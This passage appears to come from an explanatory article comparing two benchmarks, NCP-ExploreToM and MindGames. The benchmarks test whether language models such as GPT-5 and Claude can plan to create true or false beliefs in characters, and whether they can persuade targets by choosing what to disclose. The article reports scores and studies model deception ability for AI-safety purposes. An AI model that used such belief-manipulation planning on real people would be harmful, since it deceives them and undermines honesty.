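GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants overall. Its whole advantage came from the false-belief tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the models worked in text and people used a click-and-drag picture of the rooms. The researchers added the picture after people did unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot.

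Slater and colleagues also report that GPT-5's scores varied more between settings than people's did. This is weak evidence that the model is less reliable, because each setting had only 120 tasks and chance alone could produce much of the variation.

### Acting after answering wrongly

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much better at answering questions about false beliefs than at creating them. This resembles the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind. GPT-5 did about equally well at both.

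Each task has its own set of questions, so the researchers could also check whether a model that fails a task's questions fails the task too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the questions for 85 tasks and completed only 26 of those tasks (31%), well below its usual 47.5%. GPT-5 failed the questions for 102 tasks but completed 74 of them (73%), not far below its usual 79.5%. If GPT-5's failures on the questions and on the tasks were unrelated, we would expect it to fail both the questions and the task in about 21 cases, and it did so in 28.

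GPT-5's wrong answers about a situation were therefore a poor predictor of whether it could bring that situation about. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may help them with tasks where they have to act. Acting may also be easier because a model can choose the simplest way to reach its goal, whereas to answer questions it has to follow somebody else's sequence of events.

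### True beliefs were easier to create

All six models and the human participants did better when the goal involved only true beliefs. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for AI safety, because it suggests that models are better at informing others than at deceiving them.

The sign is weaker than it looks, because the true-belief tasks probably require little reasoning about minds. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, completed 88% of them, more than Claude Opus 4.1 did, but only one of the 440 false-belief tasks. If the goal is for Olivia to believe correctly that the laptop is in the break room, a model can put her and the laptop there without thinking about her beliefs. To create a false belief, it also has to control what she doesn't see.

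The difference therefore probably comes from the extra planning and doesn't show that models are reluctant to deceive. It was also much smaller for GPT-5 (8 points) than for people (35 points).

### Why the two tests give different results

MindGames seems to show that models can't take other minds into account when they plan, while NCP-ExploreToM seems to show that the best model does this better than people. The studies tested different models, so part of the difference may come from GPT-5 being newer than o3. But the versions tested were only four months apart, and Claude Opus 4.1, which is about as new as GPT-5, created less than half as many false beliefs as GPT-5 did.

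A more important difference is whether the model has to ask about mental states. In NCP-ExploreToM, the model directs everyone's movements and can work out what they believe from its own record of events. This is much closer to MindGames' Revealed condition, in which o3 also beat people (65% to 22%), than to its Hidden condition. In both tests, then, strong models can plan well when they have the information they need about other minds, but only MindGames tests whether they will seek out that information.

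NCP-ExploreToM is also simpler because its characters have no desires that affect what they do. A planning program given one rule, that people learn only about what happens in front of them, could probably solve many of the tasks. As with the external procedure that Qian and colleagues built, success doesn't require anything like a human understanding of minds.

MindGames scores the target's choice, which a human target can make for reasons unrelated to the facts disclosed. NCP-ExploreToM checks the characters' beliefs directly, so charm and invented details can't raise the score. But mistakes are easier to correct in NCP-ExploreToM, where a model that lets Olivia see too much can sometimes bring her back and show her something else. A persuader in MindGames can't withdraw a fact after disclosing it.

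Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same models both tests and adding a hidden condition to NCP-ExploreToM. The characters would have seen some events before the model arrived, and the model would have to ask them what they had seen. If GPT-5 still did well, that would show it can succeed even when it has to find out what the characters believe. If it started moving objects without asking, it would be repeating o3's mistake.
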